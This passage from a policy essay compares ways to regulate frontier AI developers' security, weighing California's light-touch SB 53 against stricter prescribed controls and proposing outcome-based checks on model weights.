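The argument for prescribing controls is that developers may not do enough by themselves. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not provide adequate protection. Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and means of enforcement, and works less well if any of these is weak. By that measure, SB 53 is weakest on requirements and verification, because developers write their own security plans and nobody has to inspect the servers.

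The same researchers compared four options for improving AI security. They expect government-enforced standards, with inspections and government penetration tests, to achieve the most security and cost the industry the most. They expect self-regulation to achieve and cost the least, with voluntary certification and conditions on federal contracts in between. They don't recommend one option for every case. Strict standards may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but lighter ones may be enough if they consider the risk milder. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, since no government has tried all four options on AI developers.

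Some of the people who developed the security levels want the US government to take a larger role. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which the government could support without making SL5 a legal requirement.

California, by contrast, has deliberately chosen lighter rules. Its governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new approach. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Supporters of this approach can point out that strict rules may burden small firms and slow innovation, as Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge.

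Prescribed controls can also go out of date. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code to protect against Rowhammer, and a regulator might reasonably have made that compulsory. Thirteen months later, *GPUThor* had defeated it on one of the cards the advice covered. A rule that two people must approve every checkpoint would also clash with Cursor's five-hour release cycle.

Neither objection applies to a law that requires a result and leaves the method to the operator. For example, a law could require an operator to show that the weights on its servers match a checkpoint it approved. An auditor could test this by trying to load an altered checkpoint on a server configured like the public ones. None of these laws requires such a test.
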